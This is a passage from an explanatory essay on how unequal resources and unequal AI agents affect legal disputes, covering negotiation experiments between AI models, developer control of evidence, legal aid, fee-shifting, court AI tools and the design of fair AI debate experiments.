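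Their main precedent is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which the parties exchange documents. Computers made documents much easier to search, which could have made discovery cheaper. But they also led to far more documents, so each side could raise the other's costs by demanding too many or by handing over large numbers of useless ones. Lawyers had used similar tactics with paper. One side printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them hard to read and to make the opposing lawyers feel sick.

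In a survey of Fortune 200 companies, average litigation costs in cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. An association of defence lawyers estimated that parties hand over more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial. Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence on discovery is too limited to prove what digitisation caused. The companies' costs might have risen faster without searchable documents, and the page estimate comes from lawyers whose clients often complain about discovery.

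Better work on both sides could help the judge even if neither side gains an advantage. If AI helps each party find the relevant documents, being right should count for more, which in the model means a higher merit weight and greater accuracy. Curl and colleagues reply that parties sometimes succeed by making a case too expensive for their opponent, which doesn't improve the evidence. They also doubt that better arguments would be worth the extra work for judges, who would have to spend longer on each case or delegate more of it to assistants.

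The argument fits disputes in which both sides have lawyers and can keep responding to each other. It fits less well when one side would otherwise present no case. More than 70% of defendants in American debt collection lawsuits lose by default. If AI helps such a defendant file an answer, a creditor with a sound claim can respond with proof of the debt, but a creditor that was counting on a default can't regain that advantage by writing a longer complaint.

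### AI agents of unequal ability

Several experiments have set stronger AI agents against weaker ones in price negotiations, not trials. These negotiations have no judge and no correct price, so the experiments can show that one side had an advantage but not that anyone reached a wrong answer. Their closest legal counterpart is settlement bargaining.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI agents negotiate the prices of real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents received the retail price. The buyer's agent also received its user's budget, and the seller's agent received an estimate of the product's wholesale cost. In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators, played both roles. The researchers then replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models, and compared results on the 39 negotiations that every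 pairing had completed.

Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did against the same seller, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. The difference was smaller for buyers partly because they had less to lose. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of about 6%, so a buyer that got no discount would have paid only about 6.5% more.

The percentages are measured against the price, so the sellers lose a larger share of their profit. A seller that pays $80 for an item and would normally sell it for $100 makes a profit of $20. If its agent accepts 14% less, its profit falls by 70%, to $6.

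Weaker agents also made more mistakes. GPT-3.5 exceeded its user's budget about 6% of the time and the smaller Qwen model about 12%, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. In a separate test of six Qwen models, the larger models generally got better deals as buyers and as sellers.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Aghazada et al., 2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its success as a buyer. The larger of two Gemini models did much better than the smaller one, but GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4o, a newer and generally more capable model. The developers don't publish these models' sizes, so the comparison is rough.

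The two studies also measured success differently. Oh and colleagues scored each negotiation on the price and whether the buyer got the product it wanted, with a zero if the parties made no deal. An agent that concedes easily will close more deals, which helps its average score. GPT-3.5 reached a deal 88.5% of the time, compared with 83.9% for GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 closed many deals as a seller, but with thin profit margins. Their price comparison excluded failed negotiations. A weak negotiator can therefore score reasonably well in one study and poorly in the other.

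Good instructions could make up for a weaker model. Oh and colleagues told the buyer to estimate the seller's costs and work out how good each possible deal would be. These instructions raised GPT-4o's score for single products from 1.13 to 1.66, above the 1.35 that Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved without them. Some of the improvement came from including the researchers' scoring formula in the instructions. But the instructions also helped a later model, GPT-5.1, save its user more money, raising the average gap between budget and price from $22.50 to $30.70 per negotiation. This gives some support to the view that skill in using AI matters as well as access to it, although Gemini 1.5 Pro improved with the same instructions and stayed ahead.

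Knowing more than the opponent is of little use to an advocate who doesn't know how to exploit it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model negotiate ten terms of a car sale, and told one, both or neither what the other side cared about most. When only the seller had this information, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had it. The seller's written reasoning showed that it understood the buyer's priorities, but the seller used them to accommodate the buyer instead of asking for something in return.

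### Whether the weaker side notices

People with a weaker AI system could pay for a better one, but only if they knew theirs was weaker. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether they would know. For one week, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them in an online marketplace. Each agent had $100 to spend and negotiated without consulting the employee it represented. The company ran four versions of the market. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

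In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Owners who told their agents to bargain aggressively got no clear benefit.

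The participants then rated how fair each deal was on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

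The participants were volunteers trading ping-pong balls and old bicycles with their colleagues, so they may have cared less about the outcome than they would in a lawsuit. But legal clients would probably find it even harder than these participants did to notice that their agent was weak. Someone selling a bicycle can look up what similar ones cost, while a litigant seldom sees what a better advocate would have achieved with the same case. According to Curl and colleagues, even other lawyers find it hard to tell whether a client won because of her lawyer's work or despite it. If people can't tell that they have the weaker agent, competition between AI companies will do little to protect them.

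### When the AI developer controls the evidence

Two parties with equally good AI systems would still be unequal if only one of them held the evidence. This often happens when the dispute is about an AI system. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, identify seven things that a developer usually has and its opponent lacks: the model, the training data, internal documents, records of how people used the system, expertise, computing power and software for running tests. An AI assistant might supply some of the expertise, but it can't read documents that the developer hasn't handed over.

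Claimants can ask a court to order disclosure, but they usually have to explain why they need the material. The developer can object that the claimants haven't shown it would help their case, which they may be unable to do without seeing the material. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof". Many of the cases they studied ended before trial. When court-ordered disclosure revealed clear flaws, the parties often settled.

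Even a well-funded party can have unequal access, as *The New York Times* found after it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over the use of its articles. To find out which articles were in the training data, lawyers for the *Times* and other newspapers had to search it on two virtual machines that OpenAI provided. After they had spent more than 150 hours searching, the programs and search results on one machine disappeared. The *Times* blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the machine.

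The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny a list of statements about the articles. OpenAI objected that this came to nearly 500 million separate requests. The eventual solution was for OpenAI to search its own data for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. Cen and colleagues note that this search could miss articles that another site had paraphrased. OpenAI also runs the search itself, although it would benefit from finding less.

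In criminal cases, poor defendants have faced the same difficulty, although the developer is usually the prosecution's supplier rather than a party. The program TrueAllele estimates how likely a DNA sample is to have come from a particular person. Cen and colleagues found 24 cases in which the parties disputed access to its source code, and the court refused to order disclosure in 21. In a 2015 California case, the court thought the defence could learn enough from published descriptions and validation studies.

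A New Jersey court disagreed in *State v Pickett* (2021) and ordered disclosure. It observed that TrueAllele's developer, who had a financial interest in the program, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies supporting it. The defence could also point to FST, a similar program. After a judge in an earlier case ordered the release of FST's code, reviewers found that the program left out some of the DNA data, which could make a defendant look more likely to be guilty. FST's published method did not mention this. The FST findings do not show that TrueAllele makes the same mistake, but they show that reviewers can find errors in a program's code that its description does not reveal.

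Courts have also accepted less than full access at sentencing. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend, even though the defendant could not see how it calculated the score. The court thought it enough that he could check the information the program used about him and dispute the score. It also required a written warning about the program's limits, including that nobody had validated it on people in Wisconsin. But a defendant still can't find out whether the program got his own case wrong.

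A judge who treated a developer's refusal to disclose as a sign of a weak case would often be wrong, because companies with sound systems also need to protect trade secrets and their users' privacy.

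## Rules that restore the balance

Most reforms try to reduce an imbalance between the parties before the judge decides, but each leaves part of it in place. Providing a lawyer doesn't give a party the opponent's documents, and limiting the length of filings leaves the more skilful advocate ahead. Some rules also keep people out of court.

### Paying for a lawyer

Legal aid gives a poor party a lawyer at public or charitable expense. The administration tried to abolish the Legal Services Corporation, but Congress gave it $540 million, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Clean Audit, Existential Threat* (2026). *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel, 2025) puts total American spending on legal aid at about $2.7 billion a year and the number of legal problems that go unresolved at about 120 million. At the average rate of $292 an hour, that would buy less than five minutes of a lawyer's time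 per problem, or about $22.50 worth. Many of those problems don't need a lawyer, but the budget could cover only a small fraction of the ones that do.

Legal aid offices therefore have to choose their clients. Pollock explains in *Right to Counsel* that they traditionally put most of their effort into the cases that look strongest, give brief advice in others and turn some people away. A right to counsel removes that choice. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Enacted Eviction Right to Counsel and Eviction Defense Programs* (2026) defines it as a law that guarantees full representation to an objectively defined group, such as tenants below a certain income, without testing the merits of each case, and that requires the government to pay for it. By July 2026, 21 cities, two counties and five states had passed such laws for evictions.

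Without a merits test, lawyers will represent some tenants who have no valid defence, and the outcome is wrong whenever one of them wins. But a lawyer who screens cases after a short interview will turn away some tenants whose defence would have shown up only in the rent ledger or an inspection of the apartment.

New York City passed the first of these laws in 2017 and budgets $166 million for it, yet most tenants there still face eviction without a lawyer. The NYC Comptroller's *Evictions Up, Representation Down* (2025) reports that the share of tenants with a lawyer fell from 71% in 2021 to 42% in 2024, and to 30% in March 2025. Eviction cases had surged after the pandemic, and legal aid organisations were losing 20% to 55% of their staff each year. The Community Service Society's *Right to Counsel Has Proven Its Impact* says the city would need at least another $350 million to implement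 the law fully. Other places have kept demand down by narrowing eligibility, according to Steward (2025). In Cleveland, for example, a tenant must have a child and an income below the federal poverty line.

More money would not help tenants who never come to court. About half of New York's tenants don't appear, according to Law360's *NYC Eviction Counsel Program Struggles To Meet Its Goals*, and they have to appear to get a lawyer. Seattle makes landlords include a notice about the right to counsel with the eviction papers, and tenants can use a missing notice as a defence. The notice may bring more tenants to court, though some may be too frightened to open the papers.

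Supporters also argue that the right saves public money. Pollock cites an estimate by the consultancy Stout that Detroit would gain at least $3.52 for every dollar it spent, partly by spending less on homeless shelters and foster care. But a city saves on shelter whenever a tenant keeps her home, whether or not she should have won, so these savings are not evidence that courts decide cases more accurately.

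Fee-shifting, which makes the loser pay the winner's legal costs, needs no public money. Suppose a tenant has a 75% chance of winning $10,000, her lawyer would cost $9,000, and the landlord's lawyers would cost $20,000.

| Rule | If she wins | If she loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs | +$1,000 | −$9,000 | −$1,500 |
| The loser pays both sides' costs | +$10,000 | −$29,000 | +$250 |
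| The landlord pays her costs if he loses, but she never pays his | +$10,000 | −$9,000 | +$5,250 |

If the loser pays both sides' costs, the claim is just worth bringing on average, but the tenant has a one in four chance of owing $29,000. The landlord can raise that figure by hiring more lawyers, which may frighten her into giving up. The one-way rule removes this threat. American civil rights law is close to this rule, since a winning plaintiff can usually recover her lawyer's fees, while a winning defendant can do so only if the claim was frivolous. But one-way fee-shifting also encourages weaker claims. With these figures, a claim with only an even chance of success would still be worth bringing. Somebody must also pay the lawyer during the case, or persuade her to wait for payment until it ends.

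### Allocating lawyers outside the market

Legal aid and fee-shifting leave the richer party free to spend more. Agmon's cap on the richer party would prevent this. He pairs it with a guaranteed minimum, which could be based on the needs of whichever party has the harder case to prove. In criminal trials, the cap would apply to the state as well as to rich defendants. He notes that Wilmot-Smith argues more broadly that justice should come before the market in legal resources in every kind of legal system.

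The objection that levelling down helps nobody regains some force when both parties are rich, because capping their spending would protect no poorer opponent. Agmon would therefore let them spend what they like, though he leaves the question open because their long cases use court time that other people need.

Another objection is that a party who cares more about a case should be free to spend more on it. Agmon replies with an example of two people facing identical theft charges. One is rich and spends everything she has to stay out of prison, while the other is poor, thinks the system is rigged and spends nothing. Agmon finds it hard to accept that a court should treat them differently because one cared more. The reply is convincing with respect to accuracy, because how much a person wants to win is not evidence of whether she should win.

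The practical objections are harder to answer. Rich people might move their disputes to private arbitration, and Agmon accepts that this could lower the quality of the public courts for everyone else. A company can also write an arbitration clause into its standard contracts, which would take many disputes between rich and poor out of the courts where the cap applies.

Equal budgets would also not produce equal effort, because a side that can argue more cheaply gets more work for the same money, as in the contest model. A bank with its own lawyers and a file of old briefs may well have this advantage, and a cap would not reduce it. Lawyers assigned from a single public pool would still differ in skill, as the Las Vegas defenders' results showed.

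Agmon says he is offering a standard for judging legal systems, not a detailed plan. If nobody could run an adversarial system without a market in lawyers, he would conclude that the usual defence of the system fails, unless every alternative is worse. This is a fair reply to someone who defends the present system on principle, but it does not help an official decide how large the minimum should be or how to count the hours of a company's own lawyers.

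### Obtaining evidence from the party that holds it

Court-ordered disclosure can give a poor party evidence that money could not buy elsewhere, but someone has to pay for the search. In *Zubulake v UBS Warburg*, a 2003 American employment discrimination case, the employer had stored many emails on backup tapes that were expensive to restore. Cen and colleagues describe how the court had the employer restore a sample first, to see whether the emails were worth the expense. The court then allowed further restoration but made the employee pay part of the cost.

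Sampling is a sensible way to avoid an expensive search that finds nothing. Charging the requesting party also discourages excessive demands, but a poor claimant may be unable to afford evidence that the court has already found worth retrieving.

Judges can also appoint their own expert. In American federal courts, the parties may question that expert and usually share the cost in civil cases. An English judge can tell both sides to use a single expert. A neutral expert spares the poorer party the cost of hiring its own and may avoid a stalemate between opposing experts. But if the expert is wrong, a party without technical help may be unable to show it, while a richer opponent can hire an adviser to prepare questions. A court-appointed expert also can't examine records that one side has not handed over.

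Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for deciding when an AI developer must give its opponent access to evidence. Their example is a publisher whose articles an AI model has reproduced. The developer says the model was only predicting ordinary journalistic language.

The judge begins by asking whether the publisher could prove its claim with what it already has. If it could, it doesn't need access to what the developer has. The judge also asks whether the publisher could prove its claim with everything the developer has, because if it couldn't, access wouldn't help.

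The judge then compares the requested access with a baseline, the minimum access needed to reproduce the basis of the claim. Here, the baseline is querying the relevant models to see whether they reproduce more articles. For each kind of access, the judge divides the benefit by the risk. The benefit is what the publisher would have to spend to get equivalent access itself, and the risk is the developer's possible loss, adjusted for its likelihood. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high as the baseline's.

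| Access (invented figures) | Benefit to the publisher | Risk to the developer | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the models (the baseline) | $2 million | $100,000 | 20 | Passes |
| Searching the training data | $10 million | $400,000 | 25 | Passes |
| A full copy of the model | $100 million | $1 billion | 0.1 | Fails |

Finally, the developer can propose a substitute that is equally useful to the publisher and has at least as good a ratio. For example, it might offer to search the training data for the publisher's web addresses. It could also refuse access and let the court assume the worst about the missing evidence. A refusal would then be more informative than it is now, because the developer would have turned down safer ways of protecting its secrets.

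The test gives judges a useful order for their questions, but its ratios could mislead them. If querying the models carried a risk of only $10,000, the baseline ratio would be 200 and the search of the training data would fail the test, even though the search's benefit and risk had not changed. Measuring benefit by replacement cost also favours material that is expensive to copy, which may not be what proves the claim.

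The test's opening questions can also work against the people it is meant to help. A defendant who wants to look for an unknown error in a DNA program cannot show beforehand that its code would prove his case. Even if he gets the code, he needs a programmer who can read it.

### Limiting the volume of argument

A page limit protects the judge better than it protects the opponent. If each side may file ten pages, and a claim takes a tenth of a page to make but half a page to rebut, one side can make 100 claims and the other can rebut only 20. A limit of 20 claims would let the opponent answer all of them. But a party with 30 good claims would have to drop ten, and a self-represented litigant may not know which. Time limits at a hearing create a similar difficulty for a party who needs an interpreter or whose case depends on many small facts.

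Filing fees discourage weak claims by making every claim cost something. A flat fee of $300 is a small part of a $100,000 claim, but it may be more than someone owed $1,000 can spare. Courts can waive fees for poor people, although a waiver also removes the deterrent. Fees also protect some poor people from being sued. Arbel notes that the cost and trouble of going to court can stop debt buyers from pursuing very small debts.

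Arbel compares judges to thermostats because they tend to tighten procedures when caseloads rise. The Supreme Court required more detailed complaints in 2007 and 2009, which mainly hurt self-represented plaintiffs and did little to reduce filings overall. Such requirements are meant to deter people with weak claims by demanding effort. AI undermines this because it can turn a vague grievance into a detailed complaint in seconds, sometimes with invented facts. Courts that kept raising the standard would mostly exclude people who didn't use AI or used it badly.

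Many procedures, such as deciding a case without a trial, exist partly because litigation is expensive. Abramowicz argues in *Law's Cost Disease* that if AI makes legal work much cheaper, courts that weigh costs openly could allow more cases to go to trial. That would give more people a full hearing, but only if judges also became more productive.

Sanctions can target misconduct without restricting everyone else. American judges have reprimanded lawyers and self-represented litigants nearly 1,000 times for misusing AI, according to a database cited in The Law Reporters' *Justice by Chatbot*. Punishment is easiest to justify for an invented precedent, which a judge can prove doesn't exist. It is much harder to justify for a filing that is just long and weak, and a fine won't deter someone who has no money to pay it. The threat may instead scare off a careful person who fears making an honest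 mistake.

Courts can also require a persistent litigant to get permission before filing again. This is fairer than refusing to read any more of the litigant's filings, since a good claim can still get through, but a judge has to read each request. Such rules can be one-sided. California's main definition of a vexatious litigant covers people who have lost at least five cases in seven years while representing themselves. A debt collector that sues through a lawyer falls outside that definition, no matter how many cases it loses.

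Random checks suit companies that file in bulk. Checking a few claims in one filing often misses the only false one, but a court can learn a lot about a company by checking a sample of its cases. If major defects affected 4% of a company's default judgments, the average rate in the Los Angeles audit, a random sample of 100 would reveal at least one defective judgment 98% of the time. The court could then review the rest before any more defendants had to pay. Random checks exclude nobody at the outset, and they help defendants who never respond. But like the audit, they miss debts already paid, and they can't be used on someone who files a single case.

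### AI tools for courts and litigants

Courts could handle more argument if judges could read faster. Arbel calculates that diverting the entire legal aid budget to the federal courts would increase their funding by only about 30%. He would instead give judges AI tools that summarise filings, extract key passages and answer questions about the documents. The judge in the earlier example could read only 1% of the pages she received. A search tool that found the decisive page eight times in ten would help her greatly, as long as she then read the page herself. In the other two cases, the party who needed that page would still lose, and might never know why.

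Arbel opposes banning AI from court filings because a ban would preserve the advantage of people who can afford lawyers. He also expects rules requiring litigants to disclose their use of AI to become pointless once nearly everybody uses it. Jennifer Bailey, a retired Florida judge quoted in *The tool isn't the problem* (Butler, 2026), similarly says that a court needs to know only whether the complaint states a valid claim and makes the facts clear. Butler works for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software and so has an interest in courts accepting AI. But Bailey also warned that wider access to justice would increase the demand on courts.

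Courts have begun to offer self-represented litigants AI tools that can use local rules and forms, whereas a general chatbot may give another state's procedure. These tools are slow to build. Alaska's court system expected to spend three months on its tool but took more than a year, according to Butler (2026) in *When courts meet GenAI*. Even after testing, the tool still carries a warning that its answers may be wrong. A chatbot for eviction cases in Arizona made the court's information easier to use but gave some inaccurate answers, according to Law360's *How Courts Can Use Generative AI To Help Pro Se Litigants*.

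Alaska's officials also tried to sort litigants' uses of AI into safe and risky ones. They gave up because the same use could be harmless in one case and dangerous in another. They decided instead to train court staff to talk to litigants about AI.

The National Center for State Courts' *How to talk to your court users about AI* advises clerks and librarians to welcome questions, explain the limits of AI and direct people to the court's own forms and chatbots. Staff may also help correct a draft, but only within the court's rules on giving legal information rather than legal advice. A clerk can therefore tell a tenant which form to use and when it is due, but usually not which defence to choose.

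These tools help the weaker party present an adequate case more than they make the two sides equal. They can stop a tenant from losing because she missed a deadline or used the wrong form, which is roughly what the Supreme Court wanted for Michael Turner. But they can't find her a witness or cross-examine the landlord, and the landlord's lawyer can use them too.

### Parity by design in AI debate

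The designer of an AI debate can prevent several of these imbalances instead of repairing them. The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues combined most of the usual methods. One model argued both sides, and both debaters wrote each turn at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. The researchers also ran every debate in both orders, so 100 pairs of statements gave 200 debates. No turn could exceed 100 words, and in some versions a panel of three to seven judges decided the winner.

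| Design choice | What it makes equal by construction | What can still be unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Same model on both sides | General ability | Skill in a particular role, or willingness to defend a false answer |
| Simultaneous turns | What each debater has read before writing | Which argument the judge reads first |
| Reversed reading order | Each answer's chance of coming first, across all debates | The order in any one debate |
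| Swapped positions | Each debater's chance to argue the right answer, across all debates | The debaters' skill in any one debate |
| Word limits | The maximum length of each side's argument | How many words a point needs |
| Panels of judges | Nothing between the debaters | Any advantage one debater has over the other |

Using the same model twice is the most direct way to match ability, but training can still favour one side. Carro and colleagues worried that models trained to be truthful would drift towards the same position, so they required each debater to stay consistent with a broader true or false view of the topic. Two copies of a model also tend to miss the same flaws. Pairing two different models might expose more mistakes, but the designer would have to measure whether they were equally able.

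When debaters write their turns simultaneously, neither has the advantage of seeing the other's argument for that turn first. Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns because earlier work had found that judges favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns. In the detective-story experiment, the first speaker did better, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the set-up. Reversing the order cancels either bias on average, though each judge still reads one side first.

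Swapping positions can reveal a mismatch even when the designer can't avoid one. In the earlier example, the expert won 88% of the time when right, and the modest debater won 43%. If they debate the same question twice, switching sides in between, before separate judges whose verdicts are independent, the same answer wins both debates about 45% of the time, and it is correct in about 85% of those cases. The other 55% of the time, the same debater wins with both answers, which gives the designer reason to distrust the verdicts and find a better-matched pair.

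Word limits stop a debater from winning through sheer length, as the critic did in Kenton and colleagues' early trials, but they don't remove an imbalance between debaters, because a short false claim may still need a long rebuttal. Panels reduce individual judges' random errors but don't make the debaters more equal. Discussion can even make a panel's judgments worse. When Carro and colleagues put similar judges together, a minority that began with the right answer gave in more often than a minority that began with the wrong one. The pattern reversed when the panels were diverse.

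A court has far less control, because it has to accept whichever parties and advocates appear before it. It can't replace a poor advocate with a copy of a good one, or ask the landlord's lawyer to argue the tenant's case before another judge and see whether that lawyer wins again. Its page limits and larger panels have much the same weaknesses as those in AI debates, and its other remedies depend on money or on an opponent's cooperation.

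The designer's advantage comes from owning both debaters, so it disappears when real parties use their own AI systems to argue. A court or an online arbitration service could require both parties to use the same model. That would equalise the writing and much of the legal research, but the party with more documents and witnesses would still have more evidence to give the model.
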